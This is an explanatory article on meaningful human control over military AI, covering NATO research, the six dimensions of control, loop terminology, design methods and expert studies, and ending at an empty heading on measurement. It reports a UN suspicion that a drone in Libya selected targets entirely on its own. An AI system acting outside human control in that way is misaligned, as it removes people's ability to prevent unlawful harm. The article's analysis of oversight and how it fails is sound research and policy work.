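# Meaningful human control in military systems: designing, measuring and training for it, and regaining it when it is lost

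## What is meaningful human control, and why does it need a test?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people rather than machines decide what a military system that uses artificial intelligence (AI) does. A person has this control when they can make an informed choice in time to cause or prevent an effect of the system. The debate began with autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Armed forces now apply the idea more widely, including to decision-support systems, software that proposes targets, assessments or plans to a person who decides.

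Most people in the debate want human control, but they mean different things by it. NATO acknowledged this in the press release for its own study of the subject. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, which relays the release, there is broad agreement that future battlefields need such control, but views differ on what it means in practice. A few lawyers dispute the premise that humans must keep control. The title of a 2020 article by Eric Talbot Jensen, for example, calls the supposed legal requirement for human judgment in war "erroneous".

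### Where the term came from

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, credit the British advocacy organisation Article 36 with popularising the phrase "meaningful human control". The organisation is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons for legality. The following dates come from the bibliography of Kwik (2022), *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Article 36 published a paper on British policy towards "killer robots" in 2013. In November of that year it submitted a memorandum to delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. By April 2016 it was presenting those delegates with a list of "key elements" of meaningful human control.

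States discussed the idea under that treaty, at informal meetings of experts from 2014 and later in a formal Group of Governmental Experts, where control remained a central subject for years. They never agreed on a definition, or even on what to call it. Boardman and McNeish compiled a list of the wording in use, which they call incomplete. It has four verbs (such as "ensuring" and "preserving"), five adjectives (such as "meaningful", "sufficient" and "context appropriate") and nine nouns (such as "involvement", "judgment" and "agency"), which can be combined into 180 different phrases.

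### In, on and out of the loop

Older terms for the human role refer to a control loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is *in* the loop when the cycle cannot finish without a human act. For example, the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft is in the loop if the aircraft's missile launches only when a crew member fires it.

A person is *on* the loop when the cycle runs by itself while the person watches and has the means to step in. For example, a warship's defensive gun in automatic mode tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor monitors it and can stop it from firing. The technical name for this is supervisory control.

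A person is *out of* the loop when the system completes the cycle and nobody can intervene. This may have happened in Libya's civil war. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a 2021 UN report suggested that a drone sent against militia members there may have selected its targets entirely on its own. This is only a suspicion, and it would be hard to confirm or rule out, because an attack leaves little evidence on the ground of whether a person picked the target.

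The scheme is clear and easy to remember, which probably explains its popularity. Andreas Tsamados and Mariarosaria Taddeo reviewed the literature in 2023 and found that supervisory control dominates thinking about how people control AI in use. But the scheme can overstate how much control a person has, as it might with the ship's gun. Boardman and McNeish name point defence, the last protection of a ship or base against incoming fire, as a task that may require responses too fast for real-time supervision. The sailor is on the loop according to the manual, but in an attack that lasts a few seconds he may effectively be out of it. Supervision can also fail when an enemy jams the radio link, or when one person has more machines to watch or more information to absorb than anyone could manage.

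In such cases people may have to exercise their control beforehand. This prior control means setting limits, conditions and instructions for the system to follow later, such as an area it may not leave, an hour at which it must stop, a class of target it may not attack, or a rule for aborting. Researchers have proposed several forms of prior control, including "advance control directives" and "work agreements", the latter borrowed from how people divide up a job. Commanders also exercise control without software when they decide whether to use a system in a given place on a given day.

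But prior control requires whoever sets the limits to anticipate moral and legal complications that an operator on the spot would have seen, such as a school bus on the road or a crew trying to surrender. If the planners miss one, nobody is there to notice it. Prior control also spreads responsibility among everyone who wrote, approved or loaded the instructions.

NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* sorts control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who holds it (one person or several) and whether it acts on the system directly or indirectly. The idea of a human "in the loop" describes one person's position at one moment, so it doesn't capture these distinctions.

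### Control in name only

Putting a person in the loop also does not guarantee that the person controls anything. Diplomats and researchers call it nominal human control when a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or power to change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish warn that an organisation may put a human into the system mainly to satisfy a policy that requires one.

They connect this with the "moral crumple zone", a term from the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a machine fails, which protects the reputations of the machine and the people who built and bought it.

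Suppose an officer approves targets proposed by a decision-support system at a rate of forty an hour, which gives him ninety seconds for each. He sees a location and a score but not the images or intercepts behind them, so he has no grounds for refusing any target and approves nearly all of them. If a strike then hits a wedding party, investigators will find his name in the log, but not the names of the engineers who set the threshold for the score or the general who set the pace. By Boardman and McNeish's reasoning, he could not be responsible for the result, even though the log records his approval.

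The main reason to want a test is that nominal and meaningful control look identical to an outsider. Both involve a person at a console, a button and a signature. An inspector who checks only that a person approved each strike will pass the officer with forty targets an hour, even after the wedding. To tell the two kinds of control apart, the inspector has to ask what the person knew, how long he had and what he could have changed.

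### The working description and its six dimensions

NATO's research group HFM-330 tried to write down those questions. It adopted a working description to give its members common ground, without trying to settle the argument for everyone else. Under this description, people have control when they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", to enable an effect they want or prevent one they don't, now or later. It is based on six dimensions of control that an earlier NATO team drew up and Boardman and McNeish set out.

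In an invented example, a brigade is hunting for mobile rocket launchers in a valley. One operator supervises six uncrewed aircraft. Software sorts the images from their cameras, marks probable launchers and, when the operator approves, sends an armed aircraft to attack.

*Freedom of choice* is the degree to which the operator can choose among all possible courses of action. She has it if she can approve the attack, refuse it, order another pass over the site, wait for the vehicle to move or ask for a patrol on foot. She lacks it if the screen offers only a "confirm" button and headquarters requires a written reason for every refusal but none for an approval. The reporting rule restricts her choice even though it isn't part of the software. Many real cases would fall in between, such as a screen that shows three of the ten options a good staff officer could think of.

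Her *ability to affect the system* is a separate matter, since she may be free to choose but unable to carry out her choice. She has this ability if she can redraw the search area, forbid attacks within 500 metres of a village or call back an aircraft on its way to a target. If the armed aircraft is a one-way munition that accepts no commands after launch, she loses this ability at launch, and any remaining control comes from limits that she or somebody else set earlier. A munition that she can divert until ten seconds before impact falls between these two cases.

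She also needs *time*. If the launcher is parked and the aircraft can circle for twenty minutes, she has plenty. If the software raises six alerts in one minute, she has ten seconds for each. According to the NATO researchers, in that time she must understand the situation, understand the state of the system, predict what it will do, decide whether to intervene, and then do so. Ten seconds is enough to press a button, but it is hard to see how it could be enough for all five tasks.

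*Situation understanding* means knowing what is happening in the valley accurately enough to decide whether to attack. The operator needs to know, for example, that a column of refugees turned onto the valley road this morning. If her map dates from last night, the software may correctly identify the vehicle as a launcher, but she won't know about the refugees, whose presence ought to stop the attack. If the aircraft will act unsupervised for a while, she also needs a fair idea of what the valley will look like during that time, which is much harder.

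*System understanding* means knowing what state the machine is in, where its information comes from, how good that information is and why the machine recommends what it does. An operator who can see that the label "launcher" rests on one thermal image, which an aircraft took through smoke, can discount the label. If she sees only a red box on a map, she must accept or reject it without knowing the evidence, and people in that position tend to accept it. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Kwik lists it as one of three ways in which a controller's awareness fails, along with ignorance of the system and ignorance of the surroundings. A better screen helps with the ignorance but does not necessarily cure the bias.

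The last dimension is the *ability to predict behaviour*, which means knowing what the aircraft will do if something changes, whereas system understanding concerns the present. An operator who has trained with the aircraft over similar ground may know that they fly home when the enemy jams the link. If her brigade flies them in heavy snow for the first time, she may not know whether they will turn back, circle or continue an attack she approved a minute earlier.

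Boardman and McNeish warn against treating the six dimensions as a checklist, because each is a matter of degree. The degrees can also change within minutes. An operator may do well on all six at two o'clock, but if somebody jams the link at five past and three alerts arrive together, she is a supervisor in name only, even though the system and the rules are the same. Improving one dimension can also worsen another. A written explanation for each red box would improve the operator's understanding of the system, but she would need time to read it. The working description gives no way to weigh the dimensions against each other. It leaves open whether ten extra minutes make up for an outdated map, or whether one very low score should be enough to fail the whole assessment.

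### Two reasons to want control

People want control over military AI for two reasons, which they often treat as one. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, British defence scientists who worked on the subject for NATO, distinguish between *meaningful* and *effective* control. Meaningful control serves legal and ethical obligations. Somebody must be able to tell a soldier from a civilian, call off an attack that has become unlawful and answer for the result. Effective control serves performance, because a commander wants the machine to do what the plan needs and to stop when the plan changes.

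Human responsibility and military effectiveness often go together. A strike on the wrong building wastes a missile and may also be a crime. But the two can conflict when time is short. Requiring a sailor to approve every shot of the ship's gun seems to keep a human responsible, but the delay could allow an attacker to sink the ship. Software that doubles the number of targets a headquarters can process each day may make it more effective by the headquarters' own count, but halve the attention anyone gives to each target. A test that measures only whether the human-machine team (the people and the AI system performing a task together) accomplishes its mission will not detect this loss of attention.

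Boardman and Butcher described control in terms of military success, as the ability to make timely, informed choices that lead to "the best possible operational outcomes". The later description from HFM-330 drops "best possible" and adds the prevention of undesired effects, including future ones. This addition gives legal and ethical concerns a firmer basis, though neither version mentions law and someone must still specify which effects are undesired.

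### NATO's research, and what four verbs require

The NATO work was done by a series of groups under the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, through which member and partner countries do defence research together. The first group, the exploratory team HFM-ET-178, had the task of clarifying terms like "meaningful human control", and it produced the six dimensions. (The paper that presents them is dated 2017 in some bibliographies and 2019 in others.) A workshop in Berlin, HFM-322, followed in October 2021.

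The research task group HFM-330, with members from at least seven countries, then worked on the subject for about four years. While its final report was still a draft, NATO also held a symposium, which NATO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* summarises. The organisers wanted to separate the popular fear of killer robots from what they considered the real difficulty, the speed and complexity of modern warfare. HFM-330's final report contains 17 possible approaches to securing control. It is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

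The researchers set themselves the tasks of obtaining, maintaining, retaining and regaining control. *Obtaining* control means first putting its conditions in place, mostly through design and training. *Maintaining* it means keeping those conditions in place during ordinary use, even after months of dull routine. *Retaining* it means keeping them in place while the task, the surroundings or the system changes, for instance when the brigade moves from the valley into a town, or a contractor updates the image software overnight. *Regaining* it means restoring the conditions after they have failed during a mission, perhaps with an aircraft already in the air and no longer responding to commands.

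Christopher Miller, a member of HFM-330 from the American research company SIFT, listed what all this requires: a definition, a test, a process and metrics. The operator's time shows why all four are needed. With only a definition, the brigade knows that she should have enough time but cannot find out whether she does. A test shows whether she had enough on the day of the trial. Metrics show how much she has now and whether the amount is falling, and a process sets out who responds and how, for example by grounding two of the six aircraft.

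A brigade might obtain control with a good test and a sound design process. But it can hardly retain control, let alone regain it, without metrics that work during a mission, because it has to notice that it has lost control before it can try to recover it.

### Is the term too vague to use?

The standing objection to "meaningful human control" is that the term is too vague to be useful for writing policy or law. Boardman and McNeish report that Kwik and several states at the UN talks raise this objection, saying that the term is ambiguous and has no unifying theory behind it. A treaty that requires "meaningful" control but lets each party define the term forbids very little.

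Engineers have a similar complaint, because the word "meaningful" doesn't give them a specification they can build to. The problem also extends beyond weapons. Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, observes that people seem to put the term into practice in diverging ways across all sorts of autonomous systems, and proposes a common set of operational principles to make their approaches more consistent.

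One reply is that people who disagree over the words still agree on a fair amount of the substance. Kwik himself kept the term and looked for common ground in the literature. He assembled a framework that includes awareness, control over the context of use, predictability, accountability and "weaponeering", the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target. Awareness comes first in his framework because it informs the choice of weapon and context and, together with control of the context, makes prediction possible.

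At least half of Kwik's list overlaps with NATO's. Both require a person who understands the weapon and the surroundings and can foresee what will happen. The clearest difference is that Kwik counts accountability as part of control, whereas the NATO dimensions describe the operator's position before and during the act but not who answers for it afterwards. This disagreement is real, but much smaller than 180 phrases would suggest.

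More practically, a working description can be tested before a treaty defines the term. HFM-330 showed how by rewriting the six dimensions as system requirements. In engineering, a requirement is a checkable statement that a product must satisfy before the customer accepts it. The requirement for time is roughly that the system shall provide sufficient time for an appropriately trained person to understand the situation and the system, predict its behaviour, decide and act. A project team can put that in a contract, then send alerts to trained operators in a simulator and see how they do.

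There is also little point in waiting, because armies are already buying military AI systems. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that as of July 2025 no legally binding international rules dealt specifically with military AI.

This reply works better for engineers than for lawyers. In the NATO drafts, "sufficient time", "sufficient freedom of choice" and "sufficiently accurate" are in square brackets to mark blanks, and Boardman and McNeish acknowledge that each project would have to do its own analysis to fill them in. Engineering teams do this routinely. In law, however, it means that one army can define sufficient time as sixty seconds and another as six, and both will pass the tests they set themselves.

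The definition is still vague, but the vagueness is now in the brackets, where it is easier to deal with. Delegations have argued for ten years about whether control is meaningful, but somebody with a stopwatch can find out in an afternoon whether an operator can do five things in six seconds.

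## How is human control designed into a military system?

Other people decide most of what an operator can control before she sits down at her screen. For example, an engineer chooses the buttons on the screen, a procurement office decides that she will supervise six aircraft rather than two, a lawyer clears the weapon for use, and a general sets the pace of operations. To design for human control, someone must identify these people and get them to make their choices deliberately.

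### Where people can shape a system

In 2018, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons presented what became known as the "sunrise" diagram, which shows the points at which people can exercise control over a weapon. These "touchpoints" run from political direction before development, through research, testing and deployment, to the use of the weapon, the option to abort and the review afterwards. Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli divide the process into smaller steps. It can have 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack, as *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) recounts. People compare the process to an iceberg because outsiders see only the last few stages.

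The final report of NATO's research group HFM-330 also treats control as part of a complex socio-technical system rather than a simple attribute, according to Nordic Defence Sector. A socio-technical system is a machine together with the people, rules and organisation around it. The report's title includes the matching discipline, human systems integration, in which engineers plan the crew, training and procedures along with the hardware. A buyer therefore can't get control from a contractor alone. The contractor can supply a screen with a veto button, but the army has to supply someone who knows when to press it and a superior who doesn't punish her for pressing it.

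Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum created a grid that sorts human control measures by layer (technical, socio-technical or governance) and phase (before, during or after deployment). They also suggested renaming the whole subject "comprehensive human oversight". Calvert describes the grid in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025).

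The brigade that hunts rocket launchers in a valley could have a measure in each layer. The technical measure could be an abort command that works until ten seconds before impact. The socio-technical measure could be a rule that an operator passes two of her six aircraft to a colleague whenever more than three alerts are waiting. For governance, a board outside the chain of command could read the logs after the campaign, with the power to withdraw the weapon's approval. The grid is most useful for showing where measures are missing. For example, an army might review a weapon thoroughly before deployment but have nobody who looks at the logs afterwards.

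### Tracking and tracing

A grid can show where people can act, but not what their actions should achieve. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for this, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates both.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not to humidity. An armed aircraft tracks the brigade's reasons if it breaks off when refugees come onto the road, but not if it breaks off only when cloud hides the target. In principle, an engineer can check this by changing one fact at a time. The system's behaviour should change if the fact is morally relevant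 and stay the same if it isn't.

*Tracing* means that the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects can be traced back to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. Suppose the engineers know that their software mistakes water tankers for rocket launchers, and the brigade knows that tankers supply the village. If neither group tells the other, nobody knows enough to see the danger, even though the two groups together have all the necessary knowledge.

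A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. An aircraft might avoid refugees because of an unnoticed accident in its training, so that it tracks the right reason but no one understands why. Conversely, a weapon might do the wrong thing even though its operator understands it perfectly.

Deciding whose reasons count is hard. The commander wants the launcher destroyed and the villagers want to live, and requiring the aircraft to be "responsive to human reasons" doesn't settle whose reasons it should follow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that turning the two conditions into engineering practice is far from trivial, and they list the identity of the "relevant human" as an open question.

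### Four properties for engineers

Thirteen researchers from Delft University of Technology, including van den Hoven, proposed four properties that an engineering team can work on. They arrived at these by brainstorming from the two conditions and sorting the results.

A system first needs an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers use "operational design domain" to mean the roads, weather and other conditions in which automated driving works. The moral version adds the conditions in which people ought to use the system. Engineers have to write this domain down after interviews and workshops with the people the system will affect, then build barriers that keep the system inside it. They might use a geofence, or adapt the aviation software that blocks commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe limits.

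One example in service is the Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile gun from the defence company Thales. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, crews use its autonomous mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. For some weapons, the domain of acceptable use is empty because no context or way of using them would be acceptable, which amounts to a ban.

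The second property is that the people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. A driver who thinks the car is steering when the software has just handed the steering back to him is in serious danger. Engineers must decide what information the people and the machine each need. An automated car, for example, may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or also her age and likely intentions. Engineers must also check the software's assumptions about human behaviour, because people plan less rationally than some models imply.

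The third concerns fairness to the person in charge. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from the German researcher Frank Flemisch and his co-authors, which comes down to a pair of inequalities:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they can't perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. Ability covers skill, information, tools and time, and it can decline as people use a system. A driver whose automated car has done most of the driving for months still has final authority over it, but may no longer be able to exercise that authority. An engineer therefore has to start from what people can realistically do and assign authority to match.

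Finally, the machine's actions must be explicitly linked to people's decisions. Anyone who makes a morally weighty decision about the design, policy or use of the system should know when they make it that they are responsible for it. An investigator should also be able to start from any consequence and readily find the decisions that led to it. Engineers have to log those decisions, including those made long before deployment. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did.

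The properties were developed using automated cars and software that screens job applicants, so they should not be treated as proven for weapons. Neither case involves an enemy trying to push the system out of its domain. The inequalities probably carry over best, because a reviewer can use them to reject a design before anyone writes code. For example, a reviewer could reject a plan that gives an officer full responsibility for a strike but only ninety seconds to understand it.

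### A method from analysis to trial

In a 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO turn such ideas into a working procedure for armed forces. They start from the principle that people make all moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a moral decision that people made earlier. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, which include privacy and freedom as well as life.

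Military systems vary in how much latitude they have. A guided torpedo only carries out the decision of the crew that fired it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship has slightly more latitude, and an uncrewed boat with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat has much more. Van Diggelen and colleagues find no definable boundary along this range and leave the matter to expert judgement.

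Their procedure has three phases, which a team repeats until the design is good enough. In the *analysis*, the team works out what the technology can do and how predictable it is, who makes which decisions under what time pressure, and where values could clash. In the *design*, it can forbid using the system in certain contexts, improve how people and machines cooperate, or give the machine a computational model of morality. In the *evaluation*, it asks whether people felt in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they found the team's decisions ethically right in hindsight.

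The third kind of design solution, a machine that weighs values by itself, is the most disputed because it seems to be what human control should rule out. Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that one might call the machine's decisions indirectly human-controlled if all the values in its model come from people, and that this may be the only feasible kind of control for highly capable machines in complex settings. They also describe a lighter version, in which the machine only recognises morally sensitive situations and leaves the decisions to a person.

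#### Looking for moral hazards

Moral hazard analysis, which looks for clashes between values, resembles a standard engineering technique called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers using that technique go through a machine part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would follow and what would prevent it. A moral hazard analysis goes through a mission decision by decision. (The term is unrelated to "moral hazard" in insurance economics.) Van Diggelen and colleagues have soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians walk through a scenario together, both as planned and with things going wrong, and mark the points where one value would give way to another.

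For a robot that searches an apartment block after an explosion, part of an invented worksheet might look like this:

| Decision | What could go wrong | Values in tension | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a closed flat | A family is hiding inside and the robot films them | Privacy and the safety of the neighbourhood | A soldier approves each entry, with a live picture from the door |
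| Choose which victim to report first | The robot ranks a quiet casualty below a noisy one | Speed and equal care | The robot reports every victim and a medic sets the order |
| Keep searching when the radio fails | The robot records people after the search should have stopped | Completeness and privacy | The commander sets the rule beforehand |

No part has to break in any of these rows. The robot that enters the flat works exactly as its makers intended, so an ordinary failure analysis could miss the problem. But failure analysts usually rank faults by scoring their severity and likelihood, and it is hard to see how a team could score privacy against safety in this way without making the numbers up.

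#### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried the method on a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They imagined an unarmed, dog-shaped robot with the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years, and a UN mission in a fictional country called Maresland, where an explosion has wrecked a block of flats. One team searches for victims while another covertly looks for the perpetrators. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Eight real soldiers then walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality and came back a week later for a workshop on values.

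Several of them wanted control without having to approve each robot action. They felt that they lost control when they couldn't tell what an out-of-sight robot was doing, and they worried that a robot in plain view might belong to the enemy. They also noticed that a camera 70 centimetres off the ground will miss victims whom a standing person would see, and that an enemy who spots the robot will know that soldiers are coming. The designers wrote new requirements from these remarks, such as a limit on how much the robot may communicate and a way to show where it is.

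The trial is decent evidence that the method finds faults before anyone has built the hardware, but much weaker evidence that it produces control. It had eight participants and no weapons, and it recorded whether soldiers felt in control, which they can feel even when they aren't. The designers also hadn't committed to a particular division of work between soldiers and robots, so the trial couldn't show whether one division is better than another.

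The method also takes time, which defence projects may not want to spend. After its symposium on human control, NATO's research organisation (STO) warned that human factors, the study of how people work with machines, could become "the first victim of speed (again)".

### Five ways to divide the work

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five such divisions. A team design pattern is a reusable answer to a recurring problem in how people and machines cooperate. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, van Diggelen chairs several NATO groups on human control, so any agreement between the patterns and NATO's work is not independent confirmation.

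In **real-time control**, one person watches the situation and the machine responds at once, as when a soldier flies a small reconnaissance drone. The person needs *situation awareness*, an accurate grasp of the surroundings and of what the machine is doing, including who might get hurt. Human factors researchers understand this kind of control well. Like supervision, it fails when signals are jammed, events move too fast or there are too many machines. Transmitting can also give away the unit's position.

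In **distributed real-time control**, several people share control of a system as it operates. A pilot and a sensor operator fly the Reaper, an American armed drone, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. No one person needs all the information as long as the group has it. This makes communication between them essential, and makes it harder to identify who is responsible when something goes wrong.

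**Prior control.** The Harpy, an Israeli munition, follows detailed instructions given before launch. It circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a particular signature and then dives into it. The person giving the instructions needs what van Diggelen and colleagues call *anticipatory awareness*, rather than situation awareness. This is the ability to imagine every morally important thing that could happen during the flight. The two-hour limit helps by shortening the period that person has to consider. The pattern fails when something happens that nobody imagined.

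In **goal-based control**, the person supplies a goal and the machine chooses the actions. Besides anticipation, the person needs to understand how the system turns goals into actions. For example, most drivers can use a car's navigation system safely because they know roughly how it chooses roads. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that the fictional drones in the 2017 campaign film *Slaughterbots*, which hunt people by their faces, would fail this requirement. They think an operator is unlikely to know what the drone would do if the target stood in a crowd, had a double or turned away.

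In **human-machine teaming**, people and machines coordinate when they need to and work apart when they can. In the example, two soldiers search a house while two robots scout ahead, and one of the robots finds an insurgent in a closet. The soldiers need justified trust in the robots, which builds slowly, and they have to stay ready to step in. Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that no AI, including large language models, could yet work in a team at a human level. This judgement is likely to become outdated sooner than anything else in their chapter.

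They admit that they chose these five somewhat arbitrarily. A designer has to decide what the person controls, when, and who has control. With three options for each, there are 27 possible patterns.

#### One drone, two patterns

A surveillance task in the earlier chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues shows how such a choice affects the operator's job. A drone has to survey a village from low altitude, and civilians may be present.

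In one version, the drone flies by itself while the operator watches. When she sees civilians, she takes over and decides whether to keep the drone low for a thorough inspection or send it higher to protect their privacy. She can respond to what is there, but she has to stay alert through hours of empty fields, her link to the drone has to hold, and she needs enough warning to take over properly.

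In the other, she makes the decision before take-off. She forbids low flight over civilians, and the drone follows the rule for the whole mission. She has time to think and to ask a lawyer, and she doesn't need a radio link or hours of concentration. But she has to foresee what the drone will meet. In a similar example, van Diggelen and colleagues imagine an operator who plots a route around a village's sacred buildings but fails to anticipate a funeral procession in the street, which they say could make the operator lose meaningful control.

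The second version also moves the task of recognising the people below as civilians from the watching operator to the drone's software, so the prior rule depends on the software's accuracy. If the software mistakes a group of farmers for a herd of cattle, the drone will fly low over them while still following the operator's instructions. It isn't clear that this arrangement meets the strict standard of the 2023 chapter, under which a machine may do nothing on its own that influences the outcome of a moral decision.

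A design can combine a rule made in advance with a person who can still change it at the last moment. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this combination is typically the best solution.

#### Choosing a pattern

Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that designers need a compelling reason to move from direct control towards goals and teaming, since each step makes the system more complex and responsibility harder to assign. Speed, silence, poor communications and large numbers of machines are such reasons. Unpredictable and risky tasks call for the simpler patterns. In war, the reasons to move away from direct control tend to arise in tasks that are also unpredictable and risky. An enemy who jams the communications link makes real-time control impossible, but also makes the battlefield harder to anticipate, and prior control depends on anticipating it. Sometimes no pattern will fit, and the system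 should not be deployed.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini would take part of this choice away from the designer. Calvert describes their proposal as a set of if-then rules that set the required level of human control based on a weapon's mission, its location and how it operates. Under one rule, a weapon that only defends against objects, in a sufficiently structured setting, may select its own targets as long as operators supervise it and can override its choices. Rules like this are easier to inspect than a designer's judgement, but someone still has to decide whether a particular setting, such as a harbour, is "sufficiently structured".

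### Do the experts mean the same thing?

All of these methods rely on people from different professions agreeing on what words such as "trust" and "autonomy" mean. To find out whether they do, a team that included two people who wrote the patterns held two-hour interviews with twelve experts in Australia and the Netherlands between March and May 2024: four in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three philosophers and one from the military.

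They used the repertory grid, a technique for studying personality that the psychologist George Kelly published in 1955. The interviewer presents three things and asks which two are alike and how the third differs. Shown a car, a Reaper and an anti-radar munition, an expert might answer that people control the first two continuously and the munition only in advance. That answer becomes a scale from "continuous" to "prior", and the expert then rates all eight systems in the study on it from 1 to 5. The advantage over a questionnaire is that the experts supply the scales themselves. The other five systems were a face-recognising mini-drone, a robot that takes orders through a language model, a robot teammate, a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet (which attacked uranium centrifuges), and an agent that spreads disinformation.

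The twelve experts came up with 156 scales, which gave 1,248 ratings. The researchers merged 111 of the scales into 17 common ones. Another 26 scales each came from a single expert, and the researchers set the rest aside as unclear. The experts most often brought up the system's autonomy, its destructiveness, the timing of control, and whether the system has a physical body.

No scale appeared in all twelve experts' sets. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided the number of scales each pair of experts shared by the number that at least one of them had used, then averaged across all pairs. The average was 0.18, where 1 would mean identical sets. Two experts with ten scales each and three in common would score about 0.18.

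The experts' ratings under the same heading also varied widely, most of all for team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training. They mostly agreed that the disinformation agent was deeply wrong, and rated the mini-drone as next worst. Yet some saw no fundamental difference between a munition that seeks out radars and one that seeks out faces. Some found the robot teammate more acceptable because it keeps people closely involved, while others objected that giving orders in loose, conversational language makes it easier to hide an immoral one.

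Twelve experts, only one of them from the military, can't represent the field. The researchers sorted the scales by hand, and they know of no comparable study that would show whether 0.18 is unusually low. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who writes requirements. A requirement that "the operator shall have appropriate trust in the system" relies on one of the words these experts used least consistently. They would have far less to disagree about if it read "the operator can change the target until ten seconds before impact".

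The researchers also used the common scales to map how one design choice forces another. For instance, a unit that has to stay hidden must limit its radio signals, so the machine needs more autonomy and the operator will know less about what is going on.

### Principles, and feedback after delivery

Calvert addressed the same confusion by reviewing the literature on defence, automated driving and healthcare. He compared meaningful human control with related concepts and drew up nine operational principles within a general framework. In the defence literature, he finds consensus on the most basic requirements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, the user should have accurate information about how it works and where it will operate, people should be able to intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable. He also finds that there is still no concrete way to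 apply these requirements.

Calvert's main addition is to include more people. He notes that Kwik's framework for weapons includes only one person, the operator. Calvert instead arranges everyone by how close they are to the machine's actions. In automated driving, the driver is *proximal* because her reasons affect what the car does now, while designers, regulators and society are *distal* because their reasons shape how it behaves in general.

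This arrangement allows a feedback loop between the people and the technology. In the work on driving that Calvert draws on, distal people update the system explicitly, for example when a regulator changes a rule after an accident or a designer changes the software. Proximal updating is implicit and happens as the driver gains experience and the car's software learns. A brigade could use the same loop. If its operators reported that the software kept flagging water tankers, the engineers could correct it, and the trainers could change the course to teach operators what the correction did.

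The explicit half of the loop leaves a record of who changed what, but nobody approves the changes in the implicit half. An operator who grows used to a machine may become better at predicting it or lazier about checking it, and a machine that learns in the field may come to behave differently from the version the lawyers approved. Calvert based his principles on existing literature rather than a trial, so they show where a project should look for this problem but not how often it occurs.

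### Do designers control a weapon, or only influence it?

Much of this work attributes control to people who will never see the battlefield. A system's designer can meet the tracing condition. Calvert counts regulators and society among those who exert control, and van Diggelen and colleagues describe an engineer's choice of training examples as a form of prior control. If they are right, a weapon that no soldier can stop might still be under human control, provided its engineers did their job well. That conclusion would be convenient for the people who make and buy such weapons, so it deserves close scrutiny.

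In the case of the face-hunting drones, van Diggelen and colleagues reject the idea that an operator who can't predict the drone may simply trust the manufacturer and the agency that certified it. They argue that nobody has then made the moral decision, because the operator hasn't made it, and the manufacturer and the agency were too far from the event and knew nothing of its particulars. On this view, designers have only influence over what a weapon does.

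But control can't depend on distance alone. The Harpy's designers foresaw the danger of an attack in the third hour and prevented it by limiting the munition's search to two hours. They made an informed choice in time to prevent an effect they didn't want, and NATO's working description of control requires little else. The same designers have no control over whether the munition hits a radar next to a school in the second hour, because they don't know that the school exists.

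Designers control the effects that they foresaw and made impossible, as long as the limit holds, and they only influence the rest. With training data, they can almost always only influence what the system does. An engineer who adds ten thousand pictures of ambulances to the training data makes an attack on an ambulance less likely, perhaps much less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

A project team can use this distinction when it claims that a weapon is under control. For every effect that matters, the team should be able to name a person who could have prevented it and knew enough to do so. That person can be a designer if a hard limit prevents the effect. Where the design only makes the effect improbable, a commander or an operator has to manage the remaining risk and needs enough time and information to do so. If the team can't name anyone, nobody controls that effect, even if many people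 worked on the weapon.

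## How can human control be measured?

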